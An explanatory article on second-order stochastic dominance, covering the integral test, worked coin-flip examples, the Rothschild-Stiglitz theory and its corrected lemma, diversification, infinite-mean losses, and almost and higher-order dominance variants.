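# Second-order stochastic dominance: ranking gambles for every risk-averse decision maker

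## The criterion and how to apply it

Second-order stochastic dominance is a rule from decision theory and economics for ranking gambles. A gamble is a probability distribution over numerical outcomes, usually amounts of money, though Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, also mention the number of lives saved. One gamble dominates another when everyone who prefers more to less and dislikes risk finds it at least as good. Comparing two curves is enough to apply the rule, even without knowing how strongly the chooser dislikes risk. Writers in finance and operations research often call it second-degree stochastic dominance, or SSD.

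Suppose an adviser must recommend one of two investments to several hundred clients. If she knew how each client valued each amount of money, she could work out the better investment for each of them, but she almost never knows this. *Comparing Risks Using Stochastic Dominance*, a paper on actuarial practice, states that under most circumstances nobody can write down the utility function on which actuaries, financial officers or stockholders act. The adviser may well know, though, that all her clients want more money and that none of them likes risk for its own sake.

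### Gambles, utility and risk aversion

The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, of a gamble gives, for each number x, the probability of an outcome of x or less. For a coin flip that pays 40 on heads and 60 on tails, the CDF is 0 for every x below 40, jumps to 1/2 at 40, and reaches 1 at 60. Economists usually use one letter for both the gamble and its CDF, so if F is this coin flip, F(50) = 1/2 is its chance of paying 50 or less. A low CDF is good for the person holding the gamble because it means poor outcomes are unlikely.

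A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Under the expected utility hypothesis, a person picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, describes this as the leading model of choice under uncertainty in economics. If u(x) = √x, a coin flip for 0 or 100 has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. A sure payment of 25 also has utility 5, so 25 is the flip's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that this person finds exactly as good as the flip. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change any choice, so the unit of utility is arbitrary.

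The flip pays 50 on average, yet this person would give it up for anything above 25, because the first 25 units of money raise their utility from 0 to 5 and it takes another 75 to raise it from 5 to 10. The square root is concave, which means that each further unit of the outcome adds no more utility than the last. A risk-averse person is one whose utility function is concave, and for such a person the certainty equivalent of a gamble never exceeds its mean. A straight line such as u(x) = x also counts as concave, so the class includes, as a limiting case, people who are indifferent to risk and look only at the mean.

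### Two kinds of dominance

First-order dominance is the simpler and stricter relation. F first-order dominates G when F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x, meaning that F is never more likely than G to pay x or less. For example, a coin flip for 20 or 80 first-order dominates a coin flip for 20 or 70. Their CDFs differ only between 70 and 80, where the better gamble's is 1/2 and the other's is already 1. MIT's *Stochastic Dominance*, a set of lecture notes, explains the relation as an upward transfer of probability, in which replacing some of the worse gamble's prizes with larger ones, here the 70 with an 80, turns it into the better gamble. Anyone who prefers more to less would accept that change, whatever their attitude to risk.

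The converse also holds. If F(x) is above G(x) over some range, someone who prefers more to less can still prefer G. Princeton University's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007) shows how to construct such a person, using a utility function that rises steeply over that range and is nearly flat everywhere else. So once the two CDFs cross, people who prefer more to less no longer all agree, and the adviser has to use what she knows about her clients' dislike of risk.

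Second-order dominance allows the curves to cross and keeps a running account of the area between them. Let a be the lowest outcome that either gamble can pay, and define

T(y) = ∫ₐʸ [G(x) − F(x)] dx.

By the integral test, F second-order dominates G when T(y) ≥ 0 for every y. To apply the test, we move right from the lowest outcome, adding the area between the curves where G lies above F and subtracting it where G lies below. The curves may cross any number of times, as HET Website's *Riskiness* points out, provided the running total never drops below zero. The dominance is strict if the total is also above zero somewhere. Without this extra condition, every gamble dominates itself, which is harmless. By a theorem, F passes the test exactly when every risk-averse person who prefers more to less finds F at least as good as G.

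An area between two CDFs may look like an odd thing to care about, but it has a plain meaning. The area under F up to y equals the expected shortfall of F below y: the average amount by which the outcome misses y, counting an outcome of y or more as a miss of zero. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, prove the equality by reversing the order of integration, and the idea is easy to see. Suppose F pays 40 with probability 1/2, and let y be 50. That half of the probability raises the CDF by 1/2 at every point from 40 to 50, a stretch of length 10, and so adds 1/2 × 10 = 5 to the area. But 5 is also what the outcome 40 contributes to the average miss. The same holds for every outcome below y. (Risk managers use "expected shortfall" for a different quantity, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.)

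T(y) is therefore the expected shortfall of G below y minus that of F. Second-order dominance compares the average amount by which two gambles miss each target, whereas first-order dominance compares how often they miss it.

### A worked example

Let F pay 40 or 60 with equal chances, and let G pay 20 or 80 with equal chances. Both have a mean of 50. Between 20 and 40, G(x) is 1/2 and F(x) is 0, so the running total of G(x) − F(x) rises at a rate of 1/2 and reaches 10 at 40. Between 40 and 60, both CDFs equal 1/2, so the total stays at 10. Between 60 and 80, F(x) is 1 and G(x) is 1/2, so the total falls at a rate of 1/2, reaching 0 at 80. It stays at 0 from there because both CDFs equal 1. The total is never negative, so F dominates G.

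Let H be the same gamble as G, but with the upper prize cut from 80 to 70. The total follows the same path up to 60, then falls only until 70, where it levels off at 5. F dominates H as well, and the final 5 is the difference between their means, 50 and 45.

| Target y | Shortfall of F | Shortfall of G | T(y), F against G | Shortfall of H | T(y), F against H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
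| 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 70 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 80 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 35 | 5 |

Five rows are enough to check every y. When gambles have finitely many outcomes, T is a straight line between one outcome and the next, so its lowest value occurs at an outcome of one of the gambles.

A client with square-root utility is risk-averse and so should agree with the verdict. For this client, F has an expected utility of about 7.04 and G of about 6.71, which makes F worth a sure 49.5 and G a sure 45. A client with logarithmic utility, who is more risk-averse, values F at about 49 and G at 40. These calculations prove nothing about clients with other concave utility functions, of which there are infinitely many, but the integral test makes it unnecessary to check them individually.

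First-order dominance, by contrast, fails in both comparisons because the CDFs cross. At x = 30, F(x) is 0 while G(x) and H(x) are 1/2. At x = 65, F(x) is 1 while the other two are still 1/2. Someone who needs at least 65 to settle a debt, and for whom any smaller sum is useless, would prefer G or H, since F never pays that much. So would a risk-seeking person with the convex utility function u(x) = x². This person's expected utility is 2,600 from F, 3,400 from G and 2,650 from H, so they would choose H over F despite H's lower mean. Both people prefer more money to less, but neither has a concave utility function, so the adviser's recommendation of F does not extend to them.

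### What follows from the definition

If F dominates G, F's mean is at least as high as G's. For any y above every possible outcome, each gamble's expected shortfall is y minus its mean, so T(y) is the mean of F minus the mean of G, which dominance requires to be at least zero. The risk-neutral person with u(x) = x gives the same result, since that person belongs to the class and ranks gambles by their means alone. The adviser can therefore quickly rule out dominance by F if its mean is lower than G's. The adviser can also rule it out if F can pay less than the least that G can pay, because the running total then turns negative at once, and F fails to dominate whatever happens further up the scale. Passing both checks is not enough to establish dominance.

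First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because if G(x) − F(x) is never negative, its running total is never negative either. The example shows that the converse is false.

Both relations are partial orders and leave some pairs of gambles unranked. If T is positive at one y and negative at another, neither gamble dominates, and risk-averse people disagree about which is better. The adviser then has to learn more about her clients before she can recommend either one to all of them.

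### Origins in 1969 and 1970

The mathematics is older than its use in economics. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński trace it to majorization theory, a branch of the study of inequalities that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya set out in 1934. *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, a survey of the field, dates the first uses of stochastic dominance to 1932 but its extensive use only to 1969–1970. Three papers from those two years gave the second-order criterion its present form. According to Grant and Quiggin's *Increasing uncertainty* (2005), the three derivations were independent.

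Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, defined both first- and second-order dominance as rules of the kind the adviser needs. Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy defined the same two relations in *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1969), with the slightly different aim of reducing a large set of options to an efficient set, which contains only options that at least one decision maker would choose. An investor could then ignore the dominated portfolios. Levy and Hanoch (1970), in *Relative Effectiveness of Efficiency Criteria for Portfolio Selection*, took the same approach to investment, treating it as a choice among probability distributions of net returns, and assumed that the investor knows those distributions completely. Someone applying the criterion still needs the probabilities, even though it doesn't require a utility function.

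Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, began by asking when one random variable, Y, is "more variable" than another, X. They listed four plausible answers: Y is X plus noise, every risk-averse person prefers X to Y, Y has more weight in its tails, or Y has the greater variance. Their main result is that the first three answers are equivalent to one another but not to the fourth.

Since their subject was risk alone, Rothschild and Stiglitz compared only gambles with equal means. In their version, T must never be negative and must return to zero at the top of the range, as it does for F against G. The equal-mean restriction follows from their choice to admit every concave utility function, including decreasing ones such as u(x) = −x, which describes a person who wants as little as possible. If this person and someone with u(x) = x must both find F at least as good as G, the two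 means have to be equal. Rothschild and Stiglitz considered allowing only increasing functions and judged that this "would gain nothing".

Requiring T to end at zero may be right for a definition of risk, but it doesn't suit the adviser, because it excludes the comparison of F with H even though none of her clients would want H. The general criterion drops this requirement and keeps the one that T never be negative. Usage still varies. Princeton University's notes include equal means in the definition of second-order dominance, while Ogryczak and Ruszczyński define it for gambles with any finite means.

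## Why the integral test covers every risk-averse decision maker

The integral test covers all the adviser's clients because each value of the running total is the difference in expected utility for a client with a very simple risk-averse utility function. Every other risk-averse utility function is a combination of these simple ones.

### The proof

Suppose a client's utility function is min(x, y), the smaller of x and a fixed amount y. Each unit of money up to y is worth the same to this client and anything beyond y is worth nothing, so the function is concave. Since min(x, y) equals y minus any shortfall of x below y, the client's expected utility from a gamble is y minus the gamble's expected shortfall below y. T(y) is therefore the client's expected utility from F minus their expected utility from G.

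One direction of the theorem follows at once. If T(y) is negative at some y, F does not dominate, because a client with utility min(x, y) prefers G. For example, a coin flip for 30 or 90 has a higher mean than a flip for 40 or 60, but a client with utility min(x, 40) gets an expected utility of 35 from the riskier flip and 40 from the safer one. This client is indifferent to anything above 40. If we require clients to always prefer more, we can add 0.1x to the utility function, and the client still prefers the safer flip by 45 to 41.

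For the other direction, suppose T is never negative, and take a client whose utility rises by 3 per unit up to 40, by 1 per unit from 40 to 60, and not at all after that. This utility function is 2 min(x, 40) + min(x, 60). When F is the flip for 40 or 60 and G the flip for 20 or 80, T(40) and T(60) are both 10, so F gives the client 2 × 10 + 10 = 30 more expected utility than G. Calculated directly, expected utility is 130 from F and 100 from G.

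Every increasing concave function with finitely many corners breaks up this way. The weight on each piece is the drop in slope at its corner, which is never negative because the function is concave. If the function is still rising at the top, it also contains a positive multiple of x, and the gain from that part is proportional to the difference in means. For a smooth curve, the corners form a continuum and the sum becomes an integral. Guo and Yan (2026), in *Optimal Loss Allocation and Reflected Free Boundaries in Systemic Risk*, write out this decomposition for nonnegative outcomes and use it to find a way of allocating losses from bank failures that is best under every increasing concave measure of welfare.

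For a smooth u, integration by parts gives the same result. Let b be the highest possible outcome. Then

E_F[u] − E_G[u] = ∫ₐᵇ u′(x)[G(x) − F(x)] dx = u′(b)T(b) + ∫ₐᵇ [−u″(x)]T(x) dx.

The first equality multiplies the gap between the CDFs at each x by the marginal utility of money there. The second follows from integrating by parts again, since G − F is the derivative of T. The slope u′(b) is at least zero because the client prefers more money to less, −u″ is at least zero because the client is risk-averse, and T is at least zero by assumption. No term can be negative, so F is at least as good as G for the client.

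Rothschild and Stiglitz observed that the concave functions are exactly the ones that respect the ordering, so the class of people covered cannot be any larger. If u is not concave, there are amounts x < z < y at which the graph of u at z lies below the straight line joining its points at x and y. A person with this utility function prefers a gamble on x and y with mean z to a sure payment of z, although the sure payment dominates the gamble.

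### Risk as added noise

Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that three statements about gambles X and Y with equal means are equivalent. The first is that every risk-averse person finds X at least as good as Y. The second is that Y has the same distribution as X + Z, where the noise Z has mean zero given any value of X. The third is that Y has more weight in its tails, which the integral test makes precise.

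Rothschild and Stiglitz use lottery tickets to explain the noise that turns X into Y. Wherever the X ticket pays a prize, the Y ticket pays either that prize or another lottery ticket whose expected value equals the prize.

The flip for 40 or 60 becomes the flip for 20 or 80 if each prize is replaced by a second draw whose mean equals that prize. A person who won 40 gets 20 with probability 2/3 and 80 with probability 1/3, for a mean of 40. A person who won 60 gets 20 with probability 1/3 and 80 with probability 2/3, for a mean of 60. The overall chance of ending with 20 is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as in the flip for 20 or 80.

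The noise here depends on the first prize. It is −20 or +40 after a 40, and −40 or +20 after a 60. Noise independent of the first prize wouldn't work, because no single amount can be added to both 40 and 60 to give 20 or 80 each time. But it isn't enough for the noise to be uncorrelated with X. Suppose X pays 40, 50 or 60 with equal chances, and Z adds 2 to the 40, subtracts 4 from the 50 and adds 2 to the 60. Z has mean zero and is uncorrelated with X, but a sufficiently cautious person would prefer X + Z to X, because it pays 42, 46 or 62 and so has a better worst outcome.

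If the noise has mean zero whichever prize X pays, every risk-averse person prefers X to X plus the noise. Someone who has won 40 would rather keep it than exchange it for a draw with mean 40, and the same is true of every other prize, so they prefer X before they know which prize they will get. We can show that this preference implies the integral test by again using the clients whose utility is min(x, y). The last step is to show that suitable noise exists whenever the test holds, and the original proof of this step contained a mistake.

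### Mean-preserving spreads and the faulty lemma

Rothschild and Stiglitz built the noise out of mean-preserving spreads, which move probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the mean. Their version altered the probabilities of four outcomes, moving some probability from one inner point to a lower point and some from a higher inner point to a still higher one, with the two shifts balancing. One such spread turns the flip for 40 or 60 into the flip for 20 or 80. Their Lemma 1 stated that if two gambles with finitely many outcomes have equal means and satisfy the integral test, a finite sequence of these spreads turns the better gamble into the worse.

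The lemma is false as stated. A sure payment of 50 dominates the flip for 20 or 80, but no four-point spread can start from a sure payment, because the definition requires taking probability from two outcomes and a sure payment has only one. In *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) identified the error in the proof. G − F is a step function, and the proof assumed a gap between the end of its first positive step and the start of its first negative one. The two steps can touch, as they do at 50 in this example.

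Rasmusen and Petrakis proposed a three-point spread, which moves probability from one outcome to one lower and one higher outcome. They also reported a remark by David Hirshleifer that shows the connection with noise. A three-point spread is equivalent to playing the original gamble and, if it lands on the middle outcome, sometimes adding a further gamble with mean zero. Rasmusen (2019), in *The Story of “Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread”*, reproduces the letter in which Rothschild conceded "there is a glitch in our proof" and doubted that the correction added much to the literature.

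Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, also reported an error in the construction, modified the spread and found that all the conclusions still held. According to Rasmusen, they objected instead that the intermediate functions in the proof need not be CDFs. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz’s Characterization of Increasing Risk*, recounts that both papers still defended the original theorem, until Deb and Seo published a counterexample to the four-point lemma in 2011 and proved the three-point version. Rasmusen and Petrakis had argued that the two kinds of spread were equivalent, since two four-point spreads add up to a three-point one. The spreads do add up this way, but Rasmusen and Petrakis acknowledged that the intermediate step may require negative probabilities, in which case it isn't a gamble.

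Abe gives a short procedure that avoids the difficulty. Each step compares the current gamble with the target and finds the lowest three outcomes at which the current gamble has, in ascending order, too little, too much and too little probability. It then moves probability from the middle outcome to the outer two, keeping the mean fixed, until the probability of at least one of the three matches the target. The procedure ends after finitely many steps and uses only outcomes that were in the starting gamble or the target. Starting from the flip for 40 or 60, it produces the second draws described above, first splitting the 40 between 20 and 80 in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3, then splitting the 60 between them in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3.

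So the mistake was in one step of the argument, and the three statements are still equivalent. Gambles with infinitely many outcomes need a further step. Rothschild and Stiglitz approximated each CDF by step functions and took a limit.

### When the means differ

When the gambles have unequal means, the noise may have a downward bias. F dominates G exactly when G has the distribution of W + Z, where W is distributed as F and the mean of Z, given any value of W, is zero or less. For example, the flip for 40 or 60 becomes the flip for 20 or 70 if we add the same second draws as before, with 70 in place of 80. The draw after a 40 now has a mean of 36⅔ and the draw after a 60 has a mean of 53⅓, so the average loss is 5, which is the difference between the two gambles' means. Second-order dominance thus combines shifting probability to higher payoffs, which everyone who prefers more to less welcomes,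 with removing noise, which every risk-averse person welcomes.

Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, showed that it is enough for the noise Z to have a mean of zero or less given that W is at or below x, for every x that W can reach. This condition is weaker than requiring a mean of zero or less at each value of W. Suppose a person with the flip for 40 or 60 takes on a side bet that loses 10 after a 40 and wins 10 after a 60. The bet fails the older condition because its mean given 60 is positive. It passes the new one because its mean is −10 given 40 and zero over both cases. The person ends up with a flip for 30 or 70, which the original flip dominates.

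The new condition is easier to check for an actual contract because it concerns ranges of outcomes instead of single values. Guan and colleagues apply it to a health policy that pays a fixed 1 whenever the loss reaches 1, where the loss has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Among the cases where the insured person ends up at or below any given level, the average payment is at least 1/e, about 0.37. Every risk-averse person would therefore accept the policy at a price of 1/e, which is also its expected payment. For a particular W and Z, however, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. When W and Z are jointly normal and the mean of Z is not positive, the condition requires a correlation of zero or more, but W can dominate W + Z even when the correlation is somewhat negative.

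### Averages over the worst outcomes

Instead of fixing a target, an equivalent test fixes a share of cases. Let Q_F(s) be the s-quantile of F, the outcome that F stays at or below with probability s. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities*, define second-order dominance by the requirement that

∫₀ᵗ Q_F(s) ds ≥ ∫₀ᵗ Q_G(s) ds for every t between 0 and 1.

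Dividing each side by t gives the average outcome over the worst share t of cases. For the coin flip that pays 40 or 60, the worst half of cases averages 40, the worst three-quarters average 46⅔, and all cases together average 50. For the flip that pays 20 or 80, the corresponding averages are 20, 40 and 50.

The two tests agree. If A_F(y) is the area under F up to y, the integrated quantile at t is the maximum of ty − A_F(y) over y, because the slope of this expression, t − F(y), changes from positive to negative at the t-quantile. So if F has the smaller area at every y, its integrated quantile is at least as large as the other distribution's at every t. The converse also holds, because a similar formula recovers the areas from the integrated quantiles.

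Guan and colleagues base their proof on the negative of this average, which is how risk managers define expected shortfall. A bank that looks at its worst 5 per cent of cases checks a single value of t, but dominance requires the comparison to hold at every value.

### Why mixing identical assets helps

The noise form gives a short proof that diversification helps risk-averse decision makers. Let X₁ and X₂ be the returns on two independent assets with the same distribution and a finite mean, and let M = (X₁ + X₂)/2 be the return on an equal mix. By symmetry, X₁ and X₂ have the same expected value given M. Those two expected values average to M, so each equals M. X₁ is therefore M plus noise with mean zero given M, and the mix dominates the single asset. For example, if each asset pays 20 or 80 on a fair coin flip, the mix pays 20, 50 or 80 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. When the mix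 pays 50, the first asset is equally likely to have paid 20 or 80, which averages to 50.

The same reasoning applies to any number of assets. It also shows that an equal mix dominates every unequal one, because the expected return on any mix whose weights sum to 1, given M, is again M. The argument requires only that exchanging the assets leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so they need not be independent. Hadar and Russell (1971), in *Stochastic dominance and diversification*, derived several theorems of this kind for pairs of independent assets. For identically distributed pairs, Hadar and Russell could predict each risk averter's choice of mix without knowing the utility function.

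First-order dominance can't establish this result because all the mixes have the same mean. If one gamble first-order dominates another with the same finite mean, their distributions must be identical.

### Losses with infinite means

Rothschild and Stiglitz restricted their theorem to outcomes in a bounded interval and said that extending it would raise "delicate convergence problems of little economic interest". Guan and colleagues state the result for every gamble with a finite mean. If X₁ has no finite mean, the argument for diversification fails, because it relies on the expected value of X₁ given M.

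The standard example is the Pareto distribution, a common model for catastrophic losses, in which the probability of a loss of x or more is x^(−α) for x ≥ 1. Its mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that a weighted average of independent Pareto losses with infinite mean is larger than a single loss in the first-order sense. The pooled loss is more likely than the single loss to exceed any given level above 1.

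The proof is short for two losses with equal weights and α = 1. No loss is below 1, so the average is at least x whenever either loss reaches 2x − 1. The probability that at least one does is

2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

This exceeds 1/x, the probability that a single loss reaches x, because x(4x − 3) is x − 1 more than (2x − 1)². At x = 10, the exact probabilities are about 11.5 per cent for the average and 10 per cent for the single loss.

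Pooling makes each loss smaller for its original bearer but exposes that person to more losses. If two people split their losses equally, a loss of 2x costs each of them x. With α = 1, a loss of at least 2x is half as likely as a loss of at least x, so facing two chances of the larger loss is no better than facing one chance of the smaller. With α = 2, the mean is finite and a loss of at least 2x is only a quarter as likely, so two chances of it amount to half the original risk. For Pareto losses with finite means, *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) finds the usual benefit of diversification, which is that the more diversified portfolio is less spread out in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense.

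Expected-utility theory cannot rank pooling against not pooling for a risk-averse person because, as Chen and colleagues point out, such a person's expected utility is −∞ either way. The result matters to those who judge by quantiles, such as a regulator using Value-at-Risk, the level that losses stay at or below with some fixed probability. At 99 per cent, this level is 100 for the single loss and nearly 103 for the average of two. If the Pareto variables are gains, as in some models of returns from research, the conclusion reverses, and everyone who prefers more to less and has finite expected utility prefers the mix.

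An infinite mean is necessary for this effect but not sufficient. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, showed that diversification can always worsen one distribution but not another, even though both have the same tail behaviour. They also constructed a process of accumulating losses for which pooling produces a first-order larger loss over all sufficiently long periods but not over a short one.

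Real losses can't exceed the total wealth available to lose, so their mean is finite. Suppose each loss in the two-loss example is capped at 1,000. Every risk-averse person then prefers the pool, by the theorem for identical assets. But the calculation above still applies as long as 2x − 1 is no more than 1,000, so the pooled loss is still more likely than the single one to reach any level between 1 and 500. Pooling helps only by making losses above that range less likely.

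## Gambles the criterion leaves unranked, and modified versions of it

When neither of two gambles dominates the other, the adviser can't rank them for all her risk-averse clients by comparing their variances. The variance is the average squared distance of the outcome from the mean. Even if the two gambles have the same mean, some risk-averse clients may prefer the one with the higher variance.

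### Lower variance is not enough

Let A pay 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, and let B pay 8 with probability 0.95 and 28 otherwise. Both have a mean of 9. The variance is 9 for A and 19 for B, but a client with square-root utility prefers B, valuing it the same as a sure 8.7 and A the same as a sure 8.1. Most of A's variance comes from the chance of getting nothing, while 18.05 of B's 19 comes from the small chance of winning 28, which no client minds.

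A client with utility min(x, 10) disagrees and prefers A, which gives an expected utility of 9, compared with 8.1 for B. The running total T for A against B falls to −0.8 at 8, climbs to 0.9 at 10 and returns to 0 at 28. Neither gamble dominates because T takes both negative and positive values.

According to Rothschild and Stiglitz, a person always prefers the lower variance at equal means only if their utility function is quadratic, such as u(x) = x − x²/60. With any other concave function, the person sometimes prefers the gamble with the higher variance, even though the means are equal. Quadratic utility is also an odd assumption, because it eventually falls as the amount of money rises. In this example, utility peaks at x = 30, and beyond that the person would rather have less money.

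When two gambles have equal means, variance never reverses a dominance ranking, because −x² is concave and the dominant gamble must therefore have the lower variance. When the means differ, variance can reverse the ranking. For example, a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 1 per cent dominates having no ticket, but its mean is 1 and its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is almost 10. An investor who scores gambles by mean minus standard deviation would refuse it. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński showed that a score never puts a dominated gamble strictly ahead if it instead subtracts the standard semideviation, which counts only outcomes below the mean, with a weight of at most 1. With a weight of 1, the ticket scores slightly above zero. Clients may still disagree about the pairs that dominance leaves unranked.

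Mean and variance do suffice within some families of distributions. If one CDF is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, F(x) = G(ax + b) with a > 0, then F dominates whenever its mean is at least as high and its variance no greater. Any two normal distributions are related this way. Not every two-parameter family has this property. Rothschild and Stiglitz constructed one, with each CDF fixed by two slopes, in which some risk-averse people gain when the variance rises and the mean stays the same. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that variance can also become decisive when a person bears enough independent risk of a suitable kind from elsewhere.

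### The weight of the worst outcome

A gamble can't dominate one with a better worst outcome, so even a tiny chance of a slightly worse result prevents dominance. Suppose a client must choose between 3 for certain and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of 2 and a 99 per cent chance of a million. Comparing the gamble with the sure payment gives T(3) = −0.01, so the gamble doesn't dominate, and raising the top prize to a billion wouldn't change T(3). The sure payment doesn't dominate either, because its mean is lower.

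In *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, Leshno and Levy (2002) discuss a similar choice, between one dollar for certain and a 99 per cent chance of a million. They expect everyone to take the gamble, but it does not dominate the sure dollar, because someone with a utility function like min(x, 1) gets utility 1 from the dollar and 0.99 from the gamble. Leshno and Levy call such functions extreme and want to exclude them.

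Whether to exclude this function depends on what the outcomes measure. Excluding it seems right to most people when the outcomes are dollars. But suppose they are days' supplies of water and the nearest well is three days away. The function is then sensible, because a 1 per cent chance of getting only two days' supply is a 1 per cent chance of dying, and any water beyond three days' supply is useless.

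### Almost second-order dominance

Dominance is unanimous agreement among the people in some set, so it is possible to rank more pairs by making the set smaller. Leshno and Levy keep only those increasing concave functions for which, at every x,

−u″(x) ≤ (1/ε − 1) × the smallest value of −u″,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1/2. Here −u″ is the rate at which marginal utility falls. With ε = 0.1, it may fall at most nine times as fast in one place as in another. This rules out min(x, 3), whose marginal utility falls all at once at 3 and nowhere else.

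The matching test on the gambles comes from Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013), in *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*. F almost dominates G when F's mean is at least as high and

∫ |T(x)| dx over the range where T < 0 ≤ ε ∫ₐᵇ |T(x)| dx.

To see why, let N be the area between T and zero where T is negative, and P the area where T is positive. The difference in expected utility is at least the integral of −u″ times T. The utility function in the set least favourable to F has the largest permitted −u″ where T is negative and the smallest everywhere else. Even then, F has the higher expected utility if P is at least (1/ε − 1)N, which is equivalent to N ≤ ε(N + P).

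Comparing the gamble on a million with a sure 3 gives an N of about 0.005 and a P of about 5 × 10¹¹, so the gamble almost dominates the sure 3 at any ε above roughly 10⁻¹⁴.

Leshno and Levy's original test used areas between the CDFs instead of areas under T, and Tzeng and colleagues found a counterexample. Let F pay 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4, and let G pay 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 with probability 3/4. Under the original test, F almost dominates G at ε = 1/5. But ε = 1/5 allows marginal utility to fall four times as fast between 2.5 and 4 as elsewhere, and someone with such preferences can prefer G. Using the areas under T, N = 3/16 and P = 5/16, so the correct cut-off is 3/8. Leshno and Levy's parallel rule for first-order dominance, which limits the variation in marginal utility itself, was correct.

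Leshno and Levy describe the remaining people as "most" decision makers, but nobody has counted them. For A against B, N is about 3.6 and P about 8.6, so A almost dominates B once ε reaches 0.29, while B never almost dominates A. The client with square-root utility, who prefers B, is therefore outside the set. If the range of outcomes extends down to zero, every value of ε excludes square-root and logarithmic utility, because the rate at which their marginal utility falls grows without limit near zero. Both are among the most common utility functions in economics. As ε approaches 1/2, only linear and quadratic functions remain, and at equal means the rule again ranks gambles by variance.

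Leshno and Levy acknowledge that ε is "determined subjectively". They suggest raising a gamble's top prize in an experiment until 95 per cent of subjects choose the gamble, then calculating ε from that prize. This would measure what those subjects do at those stakes, but the adviser would still have to decide whether her clients are similar. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* uses a different condition, meant to exclude extremely risk-averse utility functions that the earlier versions admit.

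### Third-order dominance

Third-order dominance also considers a smaller set of decision makers, but it doesn't require choosing a cut-off. It keeps only those with increasing concave utility functions whose marginal utility falls at a rate that never increases (u‴ ≥ 0). Square-root and logarithmic utility qualify, but min(x, y) does not.

Let T₂(y) be the integral of T from a up to y. F third-order dominates G when T₂(y) ≥ 0 for every y and F's mean is at least as high as G's. Integrating the earlier formula by parts once more shows that this is enough:

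E_F[u] − E_G[u] = u′(b)T(b) − u″(b)T₂(b) + ∫ₐᵇ u‴(x)T₂(x) dx.

No term can be negative. T₂(y) also equals half the difference between the two gambles' expected squared shortfalls below y. This follows from a formula that *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (Guan, Zou and Hu, 2026) gives for every order. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total.

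Suppose F pays 40 with probability 3/4 and 80 with probability 1/4, while G pays 20 with probability 1/4 and 60 with probability 3/4. Both have a mean of 50 and a variance of 300. T rises to 5 at 40, falls to −5 at 60 and returns to 0 at 80, so neither gamble second-order dominates the other. A client with utility min(x, 60), for example, prefers G, which has an expected utility of 50 against 45 for F. But F third-order dominates G, because T₂ is never negative: it is 50 at 40, 75 at 50, 50 at 60 and 0 at 80. Everyone in the smaller set therefore prefers F, with its occasional large gain, to G, with its occasional large loss.

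This doesn't help with the gamble on a million, because T₂ turns negative as soon as T does. A and B also remain unranked. A can't dominate B because A's worst outcome is lower. B can't dominate A because B has the higher variance, and when two gambles have equal means, the one with the higher variance can't be third-order dominant.

Wang and Wu (2024) proved in *The reference interval in higher-order stochastic dominance* that, above the third order, the dominance relation becomes strictly stronger when the interval [a, b] used to define it shrinks. The adviser could therefore change whether one gamble dominates the other by extending the interval to amounts that neither gamble can pay.

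### Orders between first and second

Other modifications enlarge the set of people, so they rank fewer pairs than second-order dominance does. *Between First- and Second-Order Stochastic Dominance* motivates them with people who are mostly risk-averse but welcome some risks, for instance because they have a target to reach. The rule has a parameter γ between 0 and 1. It admits every increasing function for which γu′(y) ≤ u′(x) whenever x ≤ y, so marginal utility may rise, but never to more than 1/γ times its value at any lower outcome. In the form that Wang, Zou and Xie (2026), in *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria*, restate, F dominates G when, for every t,

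∫ₐᵗ max(F(x) − G(x), 0) dx ≤ γ ∫ₐᵗ max(G(x) − F(x), 0) dx.

With γ = 1, this is the integral test. With γ = 0, F may never exceed G, which is first-order dominance.

The flip for 40 or 60 dominates the flip for 20 or 70 for every γ of at least 1/2, because the area where the safer flip has the lower CDF is 10 and the later area where it has the higher CDF is 5. Against the flip for 20 or 80, both areas are 10, so dominance requires γ = 1. Dominance between any two different gambles with equal means also requires γ = 1, because the two areas are equal over the full range. Including even slightly risk-seeking people therefore leaves all such gambles unranked.

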